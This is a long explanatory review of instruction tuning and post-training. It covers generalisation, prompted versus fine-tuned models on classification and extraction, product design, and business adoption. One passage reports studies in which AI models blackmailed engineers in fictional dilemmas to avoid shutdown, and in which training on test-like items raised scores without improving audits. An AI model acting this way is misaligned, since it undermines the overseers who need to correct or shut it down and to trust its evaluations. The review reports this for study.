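They tested three base models on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Without adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. About 500 bytes raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. The best scores on IFEval, a set of instructions that software can check, required a little over a megabyte.

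The researchers then studied post-training, meaning all the stages after pretraining. As a base model, the smaller Olmo 3 needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After post-training, bits beyond the first 10,000 made little difference. This result measures the effect OpenAI called "unlocking", although the post-training data included training problems for both GSM8K and IFEval, which may explain part of the effect.

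Post-training also raised the best score the researchers could reach. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the best mathematics score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, even though they had allowed programs of several gigabytes for the base model. Either their search missed a better program or post-training taught the model something new.

In reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, Vergara-Browne and colleagues say that the hypothesis can hold even if training on a few examples doesn't produce the highest possible score. They define it only as the claim that short programs do well on many hard tasks. But they set no threshold for "short" or "well", so two people can accept all their measurements and still disagree about whether the training was superficial.

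*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes behaviour already within a model's reach more likely from training that extends that reach. Supervised fine-tuning can extend it if the example answers are good enough. Reinforcement learning may only strengthen existing behaviour, especially when a strong penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

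The formula behind direct preference optimization, which leaves out the pretraining text, multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training can therefore make a rare answer common, but only if the model produces it at least once for the reward model to score. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance would most likely never have come up in InstructGPT's 256,000 episodes.

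Some evidence from November 2026 suggests that post-training affects more than style. *Represented but misread* (2026) links post-training to worse judgements about texts, even though the models' internal representations of the texts still held the relevant information. The change involved early layers of the network as well as the final steps that shape the output. The closest earlier study had found the opposite effect, that post-training gave a model the ability to recognise its own writing. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, cite mixed findings about knowledge. In one study, instruction tuning added little knowledge and could even degrade it, while in another it helped models recognise instructions and apply what they had learned in pretraining.

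"Unlocking" fairly describes what OpenAI did to GPT-3, because the training was brief and GPT-3 could already do most of what users requested if given a good prompt. The word describes post-training in 2026 less well, because developers now train models at length on mathematics, coding and agent work.

### How far trained behaviour carries

OpenAI's labelers could not cover every language and subject, so customers depended on the training to carry over to other requests. Ouyang and colleagues tried prompts in French and prompts about computer code, both of which were rare in the training data. They asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story in French. They also asked what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, and InstructGPT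 gave an explanation that was not quite correct.

The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often InstructGPT succeeded. They noticed that it often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 answered the question about code in roughly half of their attempts. Since GPT-3 could write French and handle code when prompted carefully enough, the tendency to treat a prompt as a request was probably what carried over.

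That tendency could also cause errors. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT gave several theories. The researchers suspected that it accepted false premises because few of its training prompts contained them.

Good conduct may carry over to new situations less easily than the ability to answer requests. Anthropic had found that AI models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes did serious harm in fictional ethical dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several remedies on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so the test score alone would have been misleading.

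Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked much better. The model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, although it had practised giving advice, not acting in them itself. Stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did documents about the constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. This may be because advice and explanations include the reasons for a decision, which apply to more situations than the decision alone.

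If the habit of answering requests does spread more easily, it may be because almost every example in an instruction dataset, whatever its subject, trains the model to answer a request. Far fewer examples train it to behave well when it could gain something by doing harm.

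## General models against models trained for one task

Instruction tuning let a company sort complaints by describing the categories in a prompt, so perhaps it no longer needed to label thousands of complaints as training data. Testing this requires giving the same test cases to a prompted general model and a model fine-tuned for the task, then comparing their answers.

Scale AI ran an early and much smaller test when OpenAI released text-davinci-003 in November 2022. It had text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 label 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labelled reviews in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%. With no examples, text-davinci-002 did far worse, but text-davinci-003 roughly matched the 91.6% that text-davinci-002 had scored with four.

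Scale had supplied OpenAI with human feedback and ran the test on a product it was selling, so it was not a neutral judge. The sample was also small, and the 4.4-point gap was a difference of 11 reviews. Ye and colleagues found that examples mattered much less for judging opinions in laptop reviews, where adding three changed each model's accuracy by only one or two points.

Scale's result suggests that some customers could drop the worked examples from their prompts. It doesn't show whether they could replace a task-specific model, because Scale didn't train one on Yelp reviews.

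### ChatGPT against specialised methods in 2023

Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with the best specialised method for each of 25 tasks. ChatGPT scored lower on every task, averaging 56.5% against 73.7%. Many of the datasets had probably been in its training data, which should have helped it.

The size of the loss varied widely by task. ChatGPT came close to the specialized models at judging whether one text follows from another (88.1% against 92.1%) but not at detecting spam (82.7% against 99.4%). It did worst on emotion tasks, scoring 25.6% against 52.8% on GoEmotions, where the model chooses among 28 emotion labels. Without the eight emotion tasks, ChatGPT averaged 69.7% against 80.0%.

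These tasks and those in the later studies below all have fixed answers. Companies seldom had a task-specific model for writing or brainstorming.

### Sorting text into categories

General models have since caught up on some classification tasks. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with small fine-tuned BERT-type models. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, tested Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, on identifying what a user wants. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, sorted employees' requests to an IT help desk.

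| Task | Training examples | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Short phrases, positive or negative | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 | Valdes Gonzalez |
| News, 4 topics | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 types | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 | Valdes Gonzalez |
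| Flight enquiries, 26 types | 4,978 | 95.9 | 84.1 | Rodrigues and Vas |
| Requests to an assistant, 150 types | 15,250 | 89.1 | 88.5 | Rodrigues and Vas |
| IT tickets, 8 categories | 33,486 | 87.9 | 47.7 | Gupta |

The first four rows give F1, which balances precision (the share of items a model puts in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging in the category that the model finds). The other rows give accuracy.

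Prompting did best at sorting opinions into positive and negative, categories that everyone understands in much the same way. It did worst on the IT tickets, whose categories include "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project". Gupta's prompts listed the category names and at most three examples of each, with no definitions, so the models had little chance of learning how the categories differed. Even a simple statistical model that looked only at words and word pairs reached 84.7%. The 40-point gap therefore reflects the lack of detail in the prompts as well as any limits of the models.

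Claude and the fine-tuned model nearly tied on requests to an assistant, but each did better on a different kind of request. The fine-tuned model did better on requests that fitted one of the 150 types, at 96.0% against Claude's 89.2%. Claude recognised 85.6% of the requests that fitted none of them, compared with 58.1% for the fine-tuned model.

Other languages and subjects show a similar split. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) found that most prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, but fine-tuned models beat most prompted ones at identifying genre and topic, where the labels followed specific guidelines. For texts about political conflict, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) reports that small fine-tuned models outperformed general models 100 to 6,000 times their size.

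Whether a fine-tuned model beats a general one can depend on which general model is tested. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812 at detecting anxiety in social media posts. It narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 0.806, but clearly lost to Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 0.846.

Studies of financial sentiment also disagree. *FinSentLLM* (2025) reports 88% to 97% accuracy for FinBERT, a model trained on financial text, and 83% to 95% for GPT-4o mini, with GPT-5 slightly behind. *Fine-tuning of lightweight large language models for sentiment classification* (2025) reports that general models can outperform FinBERT with little or no task-specific training data.

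### Rules that a label does not state

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, replaced the methods used in 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that reads a question with a list of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer. They gave Jev each paper's label definitions but no training examples, and counted a score within half a point of the published one as a match.

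Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. It did so on all 8 sets where the original researchers had not trained their method on the dataset's labels, but on only 4 of the 38 where they had.

Šuppa and Kopčan chose the papers by hand and included many that they expected to be difficult, so prompting would probably do better on a random sample of tasks. Jev is also a cheap model, not a flagship chatbot. Still, it matched or beat the papers' own prompted language models on 22 of the 30 test sets where the papers reported results for one, so other prompted models probably share its weaknesses.

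The researchers attributed 18 of Jev's 34 shortfalls mainly to labelling rules that aren't stated in the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, people had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups or the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev took the name literally and applied it to 85 posts instead of the correct 150. Writing such rules into the questions added only 2.5 points on average, while a full search for better questions added 14.4, so missing rules are probably only part of the explanation.

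Hospital billing shows how much local rules can matter. In *Comparison of proprietary and fine-tuned large language models for multi-label classification*, Arzideh, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models to assign German billing codes to radiology reports. They trained the models on nine-tenths of about 500,000 reports from one hospital.

On 500 real reports, the fine-tuned models reached an F1 of 70.3%, and the best general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 58.2%. GPT-5's score rose from 11.0% with a short prompt to 58.2% with one that included the official code definitions and two worked examples.

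The researchers then removed 150 reports that depended mostly on the hospital's own surcharge rules, along with the surcharge codes that had no basis in the text. On the remaining 350 reports, GPT-5 reached 89.5% and beat the fine-tuned models. It could evidently interpret a radiology report well enough to bill for it, but it could not work out this hospital's surcharges from the text. A billing department would still need to add them with a trained model, a longer prompt or ordinary software.

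### Extracting information

Businesses also use language models to pull names, dates and other facts out of documents. *IntLawNER* (Skura, Bouffanais and Wernli, 2026) tests whether models can find and classify references to treaties, cases and other legal sources in court judgments and United Nations resolutions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.793 with a glossary but no examples, while a model fine-tuned on roughly 2,100 sentences scored 0.849. With five examples, Claude scored 0.873, slightly higher than the fine-tuned model.

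Skura and colleagues picked the five examples by hand to show difficult distinctions. The examples raised Claude's score on non-binding declarations, which can look just like treaties, from 0.175 to 0.708. Five well-chosen examples largely replaced a training set here, though someone who knew international law had to choose them.

Prompting did worse at identifying relations, such as who was born where. In *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, Christou and Tsoumakas (2026) fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters, which averaged an F1 of 0.83 on general text. GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66, both with a minimal prompt that contained no examples. The legal and billing results suggest that a fuller prompt would have narrowed the gap.

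Clinical studies give mixed results:

- In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), nine open general models without examples all scored below fine-tuned BERT models. After fine-tuning, all eight with at least 13 billion parameters scored above them.
- In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with worked examples scored 0.875 on Japanese primary-care notes. An open model fine-tuned on 500 notes scored 0.906, too small a difference to rule out chance.
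- In *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models*, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters performed about as well as a second human annotator on four kinds of report. GPT-4, without examples, did so on three.

The best results in the first of these studies came from combining the two approaches, by fine-tuning general models on the task's own data.

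On at least one business task, prompting now leaves little room for improvement. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) tests whether two records describe the same person or company, which banks need to know when they check customers against sanctions lists. Models from early 2023 scored 92% to 94% without examples, and those from late 2025 scored 98% to 99%. The rules in use at the time scored 91.3%.

General models therefore now match models trained for one task on some tasks whose answers follow from the text and common knowledge. They still do worse on many tasks that depend on an organisation's own categories, although most of these studies used cheaper or older models than the best on sale in late 2026.

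### What a few hundred labels add

When a prompt doesn't work well enough, a company may need far fewer labels than it would have in 2020. Šuppa and Kopčan tried several methods with 500 training labels on 13 tasks where Jev had scored lower than the published method, and measured how much of that gap each one closed. If Jev scored 60 with a prompt and the published method scored 80, a score of 70 would close half the gap.

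| Method | Median share of gap closed | Typical cost of building it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for better questions and fitting a small statistical model to Jev's answers | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning a small model of the BERT type | 59% | 0.4 hours on a graphics processor |
| Fine-tuning an open general model with 27 billion parameters | 97% | 1 hour on a graphics processor |

The third method used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The costs exclude labelling. All three methods also used between 376 and 1,000 further labels to choose the best version, so the total needed was about 900 to 1,500 labels.

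The number of labels a classifier needs to beat a prompted model varies widely. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) trained a small classifier on increasing amounts of data and compared it with Jev. The classifier needed 100 to 250 labels to overtake Jev on hate speech, and 2,500 to 5,000 on one set of user requests. On another set of requests, it had no clear lead even with the full training set.

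### When fine-tuning pays for itself

Even if a prompt and a fine-tuned model are equally accurate, they differ in cost. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company sorts support tickets. A prompted general model costs $0.002 a ticket. A small fine-tuned model costs $0.0001 a ticket, plus $10,000 to label the data and build it. Fine-tuning saves $0.0019 a ticket, so it pays for itself after

$$\frac{10{,}000}{0.002-0.0001}\approx 5.3\text{ million tickets}.$$

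A company with a million tickets a month would reach that point in just over five months, but one with 10,000 a month would need about 44 years, so it should use the prompt.

Real prices can change the result a lot. Valdes Gonzalez estimated in January 2026 that sorting a million news articles cost $276 with GPT-4o and no examples, and about $10 with a fine-tuned model. At those prices, a business would have to sort about 38 million articles to recover $10,000. Jev's median cost in Šuppa and Kopčan's tests was $0.05 per thousand items. The fine-tuned model in the invented example costs more than that to run, so switching to it from Jev would never pay on running costs alone.

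Accuracy can matter more than either price. If the fine-tuned model sorted five more tickets in every hundred correctly, and each mistake cost $1 of staff time, it would save another $0.05 a ticket. The company would then recover its $10,000 after about 193,000 tickets instead of 5.3 million.

The small model is also faster. Rodrigues and Vas measured a typical response time of 2.4 milliseconds for their fine-tuned model and 981 milliseconds for Claude. Claude's delay is noticeable in a spoken conversation.

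Prompting works better when the categories change. Rodrigues and Vas divided 150 types of request between two imaginary apps and trained a model on the 75 types for the first app. It scored 96.8% on that app and zero on the second, because it could not output a label it had never seen. Claude scored about 94% on both after the researchers changed the list of request types in its prompt. A company that often adds products or departments would have to keep collecting labeled examples and retraining a model built for one task.

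### Labelled cases for testing

A company that prompts a general model instead of training its own still needs labelled cases to test whether its prompt works. Šuppa and Kopčan could not tell from a task's description whether a prompt would be enough. Asking the model how confident it is cannot replace this testing. In one of Gupta's tests, GPT-4o mini's stated confidence was 100% for every ticket, but only 45.9% of its answers were right.

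Testing takes much less data than training traditionally did. If a prompt gets 90% of 250 randomly chosen tickets right, its true accuracy is probably within about 4 points of that. With 1,000 tickets the margin is about 2 points. At a minute each, labelling 1,000 takes about 17 hours. The company must keep these tickets out of the prompt and any fine-tuning, or the test will overstate how well the system handles new tickets.

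A company can also use labelled cases to choose which decisions to leave to staff. Gupta assumed that a wrongly routed ticket costs five times as much as having a person sort it. He used labelled tickets to set a confidence cutoff, below which the simple statistical model passed tickets to staff. Wrong routes fell from 15.3% of tickets to 3.5%, with about 30% going to staff. When he applied the same costs to the prompted models, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person, and the other routed 19 out of 1,000.

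Test results go out of date as the work changes. Iqbal and colleagues give the example of a bank where complaints rise from 10% of messages to 40% after an outage. If a model sorted 70% of complaints and 95% of other messages correctly, its overall accuracy would fall from 92.5% to 85%, although neither the model nor the prompt had changed.

When another AI model labels the test cases, people need to check its work. Skura and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 produce the first version of their legal labels, and human reviewers left 89.6% of the final ones unchanged. Where Claude and the reviewers had marked the same passage, they agreed almost perfectly on its type. But Claude had missed 325 references, which could not have been found by comparing only the passages it had marked.

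## How products came to be built on instruction-following models

In January 2021, OpenAI offered its first instruction-following models as an experiment alongside GPT-3. Three years later it retired the original GPT-3. The company's business grew very fast in between, but its base models, prices, interface and contracts also changed, so the order of events matters for judging what instruction tuning contributed.

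### From a beta to the default

On 18 November 2021, OpenAI dropped the API's waiting list for new developers in supported countries, saying that progress with safeguards had made this possible. It listed the instruct models and a free content filter among the year's improvements. On 27 January 2022, OpenAI made the instruct models the default. That April, Weights & Biases' *New Versions of GPT-3 and Codex via the OpenAI API* reproduced a notice in which OpenAI cited "overwhelmingly positive feedback" but gave no figures.

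OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on 28 November 2022 and ChatGPT, a free website, two days later. It trained ChatGPT much as it had trained InstructGPT, but on conversations. OpenAI said at the launch that trainers wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, and that the team mixed these with the InstructGPT data, converted into dialogues. Trainers also ranked alternative versions of the chatbot's messages to them. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. According to a report that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his weblog, some OpenAI employees had bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000.

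Microsoft began offering OpenAI's models through its cloud platform, Azure, in November 2021. According to Microsoft's *General availability of Azure OpenAI Service*, it opened the service to more businesses in January 2023, although they still had to apply and describe their intended use. One customer, Moveworks, used it to find gaps in companies' internal help pages and draft articles to fill them.

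On 1 March 2023, OpenAI released ChatGPT's model, gpt-3.5-turbo, through its API. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists among the first users Snapchat, which added a chatbot, and the study site Quizlet, which had worked with OpenAI for three years and added an AI tutor. By July, the chat version of the API accounted for 97% of GPT use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability*. OpenAI released ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies, on 28 August. By late 2026, it also offered products for particular industries, such as ChatGPT for Financial Services.

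### One request in a customer-service product

In a hypothetical example, a customer tells a kitchenware shop that the kettle in order 4417 arrived with a cracked lid, and asks for a refund. The shop's software puts this message inside a much longer prompt, most of it in ordinary English.

The prompt starts with standing rules, known as the system message. The developer might write that the model answers customers of a kitchenware shop, keeps its replies short and friendly, offers refunds only within 30 days of delivery, and refers any report of an injury to a human. An instruction-tuned model treats these sentences as rules for its reply, while a base model treats them as the opening of a document, perhaps a staff handbook, and is likely to continue with another rule. Early chat models did not always follow the system message. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) advertised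 "more reliable steerability via the system message" in the company's new model versions.

The software then searches the shop's documents and pastes the paragraph on damaged goods into the prompt. This technique is older than ChatGPT and works with base models. In March 2021, OpenAI had a service that found relevant documents and added them to GPT-3's prompt, and the company suggested using it for customer-support bots. But a base model is less likely than an instruction-following model to rely only on the pasted text when told to. If the shop's policy doesn't mention cracked lids, the most probable continuation is the terms usually found in return policies on the web.

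The customer's message comes next. The chat API takes a list of messages, each labeled with its author, and turns the list into one sequence of tokens with markers between the messages. OpenAI's chat models have learned this layout, so they write one reply and stop. A base model would probably write the shop's reply, then the customer's thanks, then a new question, because transcripts tend to continue that way. The developer could cut the output off at the customer's next line, but would have to build and test that step.

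The refund depends on when the kettle arrived. The developer has listed two functions the model may call, one that looks up an order and one that opens a return. The model responds with the name of the first function and the number 4417 in JSON, a standard format for structured data. The developer's code then runs the function and passes the result back to the model, as Willison explained when OpenAI introduced the feature in June 2023. If the result shows that the kettle arrived six days ago, the model can call the second function.

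OpenAI had fine-tuned its models to recognise when they needed a function and to write the call in the right form. A base model might skip the call and invent a delivery date, because in transcripts the order details usually follow the agent's promise to check. OpenAI still advised developers to have users confirm any action with real-world effects, partly because the text a tool returns can contain instructions that the model might follow.

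Finally, the shop wants the output in a fixed format, with a reply for the customer, a topic for its statistics, and a yes or no on whether a person should read the case. An extra sentence before the JSON would be harmless in a chat window but could crash a program that expects only JSON. OpenAI promised only that its tuned models would produce structured data "more reliably", so the developer's code still has to check the format and ask again if it is wrong.

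The product works only if the model gets all five parts right. If the model gets each part right 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it gets all five right in about 59% of requests. At 98% for each part, it gets all five right in about 90% of requests. A moderate improvement in following instructions can therefore make an unusable product usable.

A skilled developer could build a version of this on a base model by filling the prompt with complete sample conversations. But the shop would need another sample conversation for nearly every exception to its rules, whereas with a tuned model it can usually add a single sentence instead.

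### Changing the text instead of the model

Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. If the policy is in the prompt, the developer changes one number, and the model uses the new policy with the next customer. If the shop had instead fine-tuned its own model on past replies, many of those examples would now be wrong, and it would have to correct them and retrain the model.

The provider also gains, because customers with different prompts can share one model on the same computers. In March 2023, OpenAI ran requests on shared machines by default and charged for each request. It estimated that reserving machines could make sense for developers who used more than about 450 million tokens a day. At $0.002 per thousand tokens, that many would cost $900, and they would cover 300,000 calls to the model if each call used 1,500 tokens. A shop that made 1,000 such calls a day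 would pay $3 and would have no reason to run its own model.

As with few-shot prompts, the shop pays for its instructions with every call. At the June 2023 input price, 800 tokens of rules cost 0.12 cents per call, or $1,200 per million calls.

A prompt is also easier to move to a new model than a fine-tuned model is to replace. OpenAI reported that early testers had switched from text-davinci-003 to gpt-3.5-turbo with only small adjustments to their prompts. Customers who had fine-tuned GPT-3 had to train replacements before January 2024, which OpenAI acknowledged was "challenging". The same thing happened to later customers when OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set a shutdown date of 23 October 2026 for fine-tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo and of GPT-3's replacements.

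The disadvantage is that the same prompt can produce different behaviour after an upgrade. OpenAI said in July 2023 that a new version might do worse on some tasks, and it let customers stay on a fixed version for a time. It had planned to withdraw the March 2023 versions that September, but after customer feedback it kept them until at least June 2024. A company that depends on a prompt needs to rerun its test cases whenever the model changes.

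### Rival explanations for the growth

OpenAI had revenue of $28 million in 2022 and was reportedly on track for $1 billion in 2023, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Enterprise*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Instruction-following models had been the default on the API for eleven months of 2022. Instruction tuning alone therefore did not set off the growth, at least not quickly. Companies need time to build products, so some of the revenue in 2023 may have come from work that began when the default changed. But many other things had changed by then:

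| Change | When customers got it |
|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Beta in January 2021, default in January 2022 |
| Stronger base models, including training on code | GPT-3.5 models in 2022, GPT-4 in March 2023 |
| Content filters | By March 2021 |
| Chat interface | Website in November 2022, API in March 2023 |
| Lower prices | Free website in November 2022, tenfold cut on the API in March 2023 |
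| Longer inputs | 16,000 tokens in June 2023, 128,000 in November 2023 |
| Privacy and security terms | Azure from November 2021, OpenAI's API in March 2023, ChatGPT Enterprise in August 2023 |

Models began accepting longer inputs only after ChatGPT had reached its first million users, so longer inputs can't explain that early growth. They did later let companies paste in far more of their own documents. By OpenAI's estimate, 16,000 tokens is about 20 pages. Content filters were available before 2023, so they can't explain a jump that year by themselves. Azure's security terms were also available early, but only to customers whose applications Microsoft accepted.

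Several companies banned employees from using ChatGPT because it lacked the privacy and security features they required, according to Synthedia's *ChatGPT Enterprise*. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data by default and, on the same day, ended its pre-launch review of applications. But many employees didn't wait for a company contract. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) reports that people had registered accounts with work email addresses at over 80% of Fortune 500 firms, the largest in the United States. One account was enough for a firm to count, so the figure shows how widely people tried ChatGPT but not how much they used it.

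There is better evidence for the role of stronger base models. According to the benchmark comparisons, much of text-davinci-002's ability came from a new base model trained partly on code. Gudibande and colleagues varied the size of their base models and the amount of ChatGPT output they trained them on. More output closed little of the gap to ChatGPT on tasks the output didn't cover well, so they concluded that developers of open models would gain most by building better base models. Training on another model's answers was a weaker form of tuning than OpenAI's, but the result still makes it unlikely that tuning the 2020 version of GPT-3 more thoroughly would have produced ChatGPT.

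Another dispute is over which kind of tuning mattered. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online post from the months after ChatGPT's launch, one participant credited most of ChatGPT's success to reinforcement learning from human feedback, saying it was almost the only difference from GPT-3. The post's author replied that the underlying model had also improved significantly, and that supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. On this view, ChatGPT had its impact because people had not realised how capable language models already were.

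The first participant then pointed to Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which was notorious for hostile replies. An outsider had guessed that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF. If so, its failure would suggest that RLHF determines whether a company can sell a chatbot. Whether or not the guess was right, another commenter pointed out, average benchmark scores may be a poor measure of commercial value, because a company also has to worry about the worst output that a hostile user can provoke. RLHF might improve the typical answer only a little but prevent many of the bad ones. Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-003 no better on average than text-davinci-002, but their benchmarks could not have measured that benefit.

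John Schulman, who led the team that developed ChatGPT, told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley in an interview that 30 or 40 friends and relatives had tested it before its release and that "no one really raved about it". He thought it became popular mainly because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. It also made things up slightly less, and people learned from each other how to use it.

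This fits OpenAI's older account of tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had. If that account is right, tuning should help newcomers much more than experts, who could already get good results from a base model. Human ratings and benchmarks of OpenAI's models mostly support this, since base models did much better against tuned ones with a few-shot prompt than without one.

Companies may have accepted a small loss of ability in exchange for a model that anyone on their staff could use. OpenAI's measurements of the alignment tax and *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) both show signs that tuning makes models forget some of what they had learned. But tuning can also do more than make old abilities easier to reach. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that suitable training greatly improved models' ability to take in new knowledge and use it to answer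 questions with several steps.

It may be impossible to divide the credit between instruction tuning and the chat window. People type plain requests into a chat window, and a base model handles those badly. A tuned model without a chat window was on sale for most of 2022, but its market was fairly small. Suppose 100 companies would buy a product that is both easy to use and cheap, and none would buy one that is only easy or only cheap. Removing either quality would lose all 100 sales, so each quality could be credited with all of them.

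To separate the explanations, researchers could give developers the same base model with and without instruction tuning, at the same price and through the same interface, and count how many built a product that passed a fixed test. No such experiment seems to have been published. OpenAI's records from the weeks around 27 January 2022 would be the next best evidence, because the company changed its default model then, ten months before ChatGPT and more than a year before the large price cut. OpenAI has publicly described customers' feedback on that change only in general terms.

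The most informative public figure is that 97% of OpenAI's API use went through the chat version in July 2023. The remaining 3% covered base models, the older instruct models and customers' fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, so hardly anyone was still building on base models through OpenAI. In its documentation for *babbage-002*, one of the base models that replaced GPT-3, OpenAI advises most customers to use GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 instead. But gpt-3.5-turbo also had a newer base model and cost a tenth as much as earlier GPT-3.5 models, and customers could never choose between tuned and untuned versions of it at the same price.

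## Business use in records, surveys and field trials

OpenAI's 97% figure from July 2023 shows which models developers chose, but not what companies did with them. Much more evidence of that is now available. AI companies publish summaries of their customers' traffic, official surveys record whether firms use AI, and economists have tested AI tools with people at work.

### What AI companies' records show

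Anthropic classifies samples of the requests that customers' software sends to its Claude models through the API. In November 2025, 46% of this traffic concerned computer and mathematical tasks, mostly programming, according to its January report (Anthropic, 2026). The most common task was fixing software errors, which accounted for one in ten sampled requests. Office and administrative work, such as managing email and processing documents, made up 13%, up three percentage points from August.

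Most of the prompts customers typed into OpenAI's Playground for InstructGPT were requests for writing or ideas. OpenAI's list of uses had no category for code.

Business traffic is also concentrated in a few tasks. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the ten most common tasks made up 33% of API traffic in February, up from 28% the previous August. Two smaller uses had at least doubled their share in three months. One was sales outreach, including researching possible customers and drafting cold emails, and the other was monitoring markets and proposing trades.

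Anthropic also estimates how much of the work customers hand over completely. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts an exchange as automated if the user gives Claude a task, such as translating a document, with little or no further input. In September 2025, Anthropic estimated that 77% of business API use was automated, compared with about half of conversations on Claude's website.

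That share has since fallen. The March report says automation on the API "decreased sharply", although it also describes coding there as moving to more automated workflows. Part of the fall may be due to how Anthropic sorts the traffic. Its programming agent, Claude Code, splits a job into many small calls, and Anthropic labels each one as a separate task.

An exchange can count as automated even when the business process it belongs to is not. For example, a shop's software might use Claude to draft replies to complaints, with an employee reading every draft before sending it. Anthropic's samples also exclude companies that reach Claude through another firm's cloud service, and those companies may use it differently.

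OpenAI measures business use mainly in tokens. Its *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that in June, its agent Codex produced 64% of the text that Codex and ChatGPT generated for enterprise customers. An agent writes far more text per job than a chatbot, so this doesn't mean that Codex did 64% of the jobs. The number of Codex users in legal departments had grown 108-fold since February, compared with 5-fold in engineering. OpenAI gave no starting numbers, but legal departments presumably began with very few users.

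The same report compares typical customers with the top 10%, ranked by output tokens per user. The top group produced 2.6 times as many tokens per user in January and 8.3 times as many in June. Some gap is inevitable because OpenAI chose the top firms by the same measure it compared. The gap's growth is more informative, and suggests that a minority of firms have changed how they work much faster than the rest.

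Measures of growth can differ widely. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that in one year ChatGPT message volume grew 8-fold and the average organisation's use of reasoning tokens through the API grew 320-fold. Reasoning tokens are the working that some models write before an answer. Such models were new at the start of that year, so the count began near zero. heise online's *OpenAI publishes a vague report on the state of AI in companies* highlighted a smaller increase of 30% in messages per employee over the year.

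OpenAI and Anthropic charge for usage and benefit when it appears to be growing quickly. Their usage counts are probably accurate, but the companies decide which ones to publish, and outsiders can't check them. Still, records can correct survey errors. Many surveys had found that executives used AI more than other staff, but in OpenAI's records, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives six months after their company adopted ChatGPT.

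In an Anthropic survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 86% said Claude made them faster, 82% said it widened the scope of their work, and 69% said it improved the quality. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five recent sessions, which would remove most people who had tried Claude and given up. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often required reorganising people's roles. If so, a company needs more than a model that follows instructions well.

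### How many firms use AI

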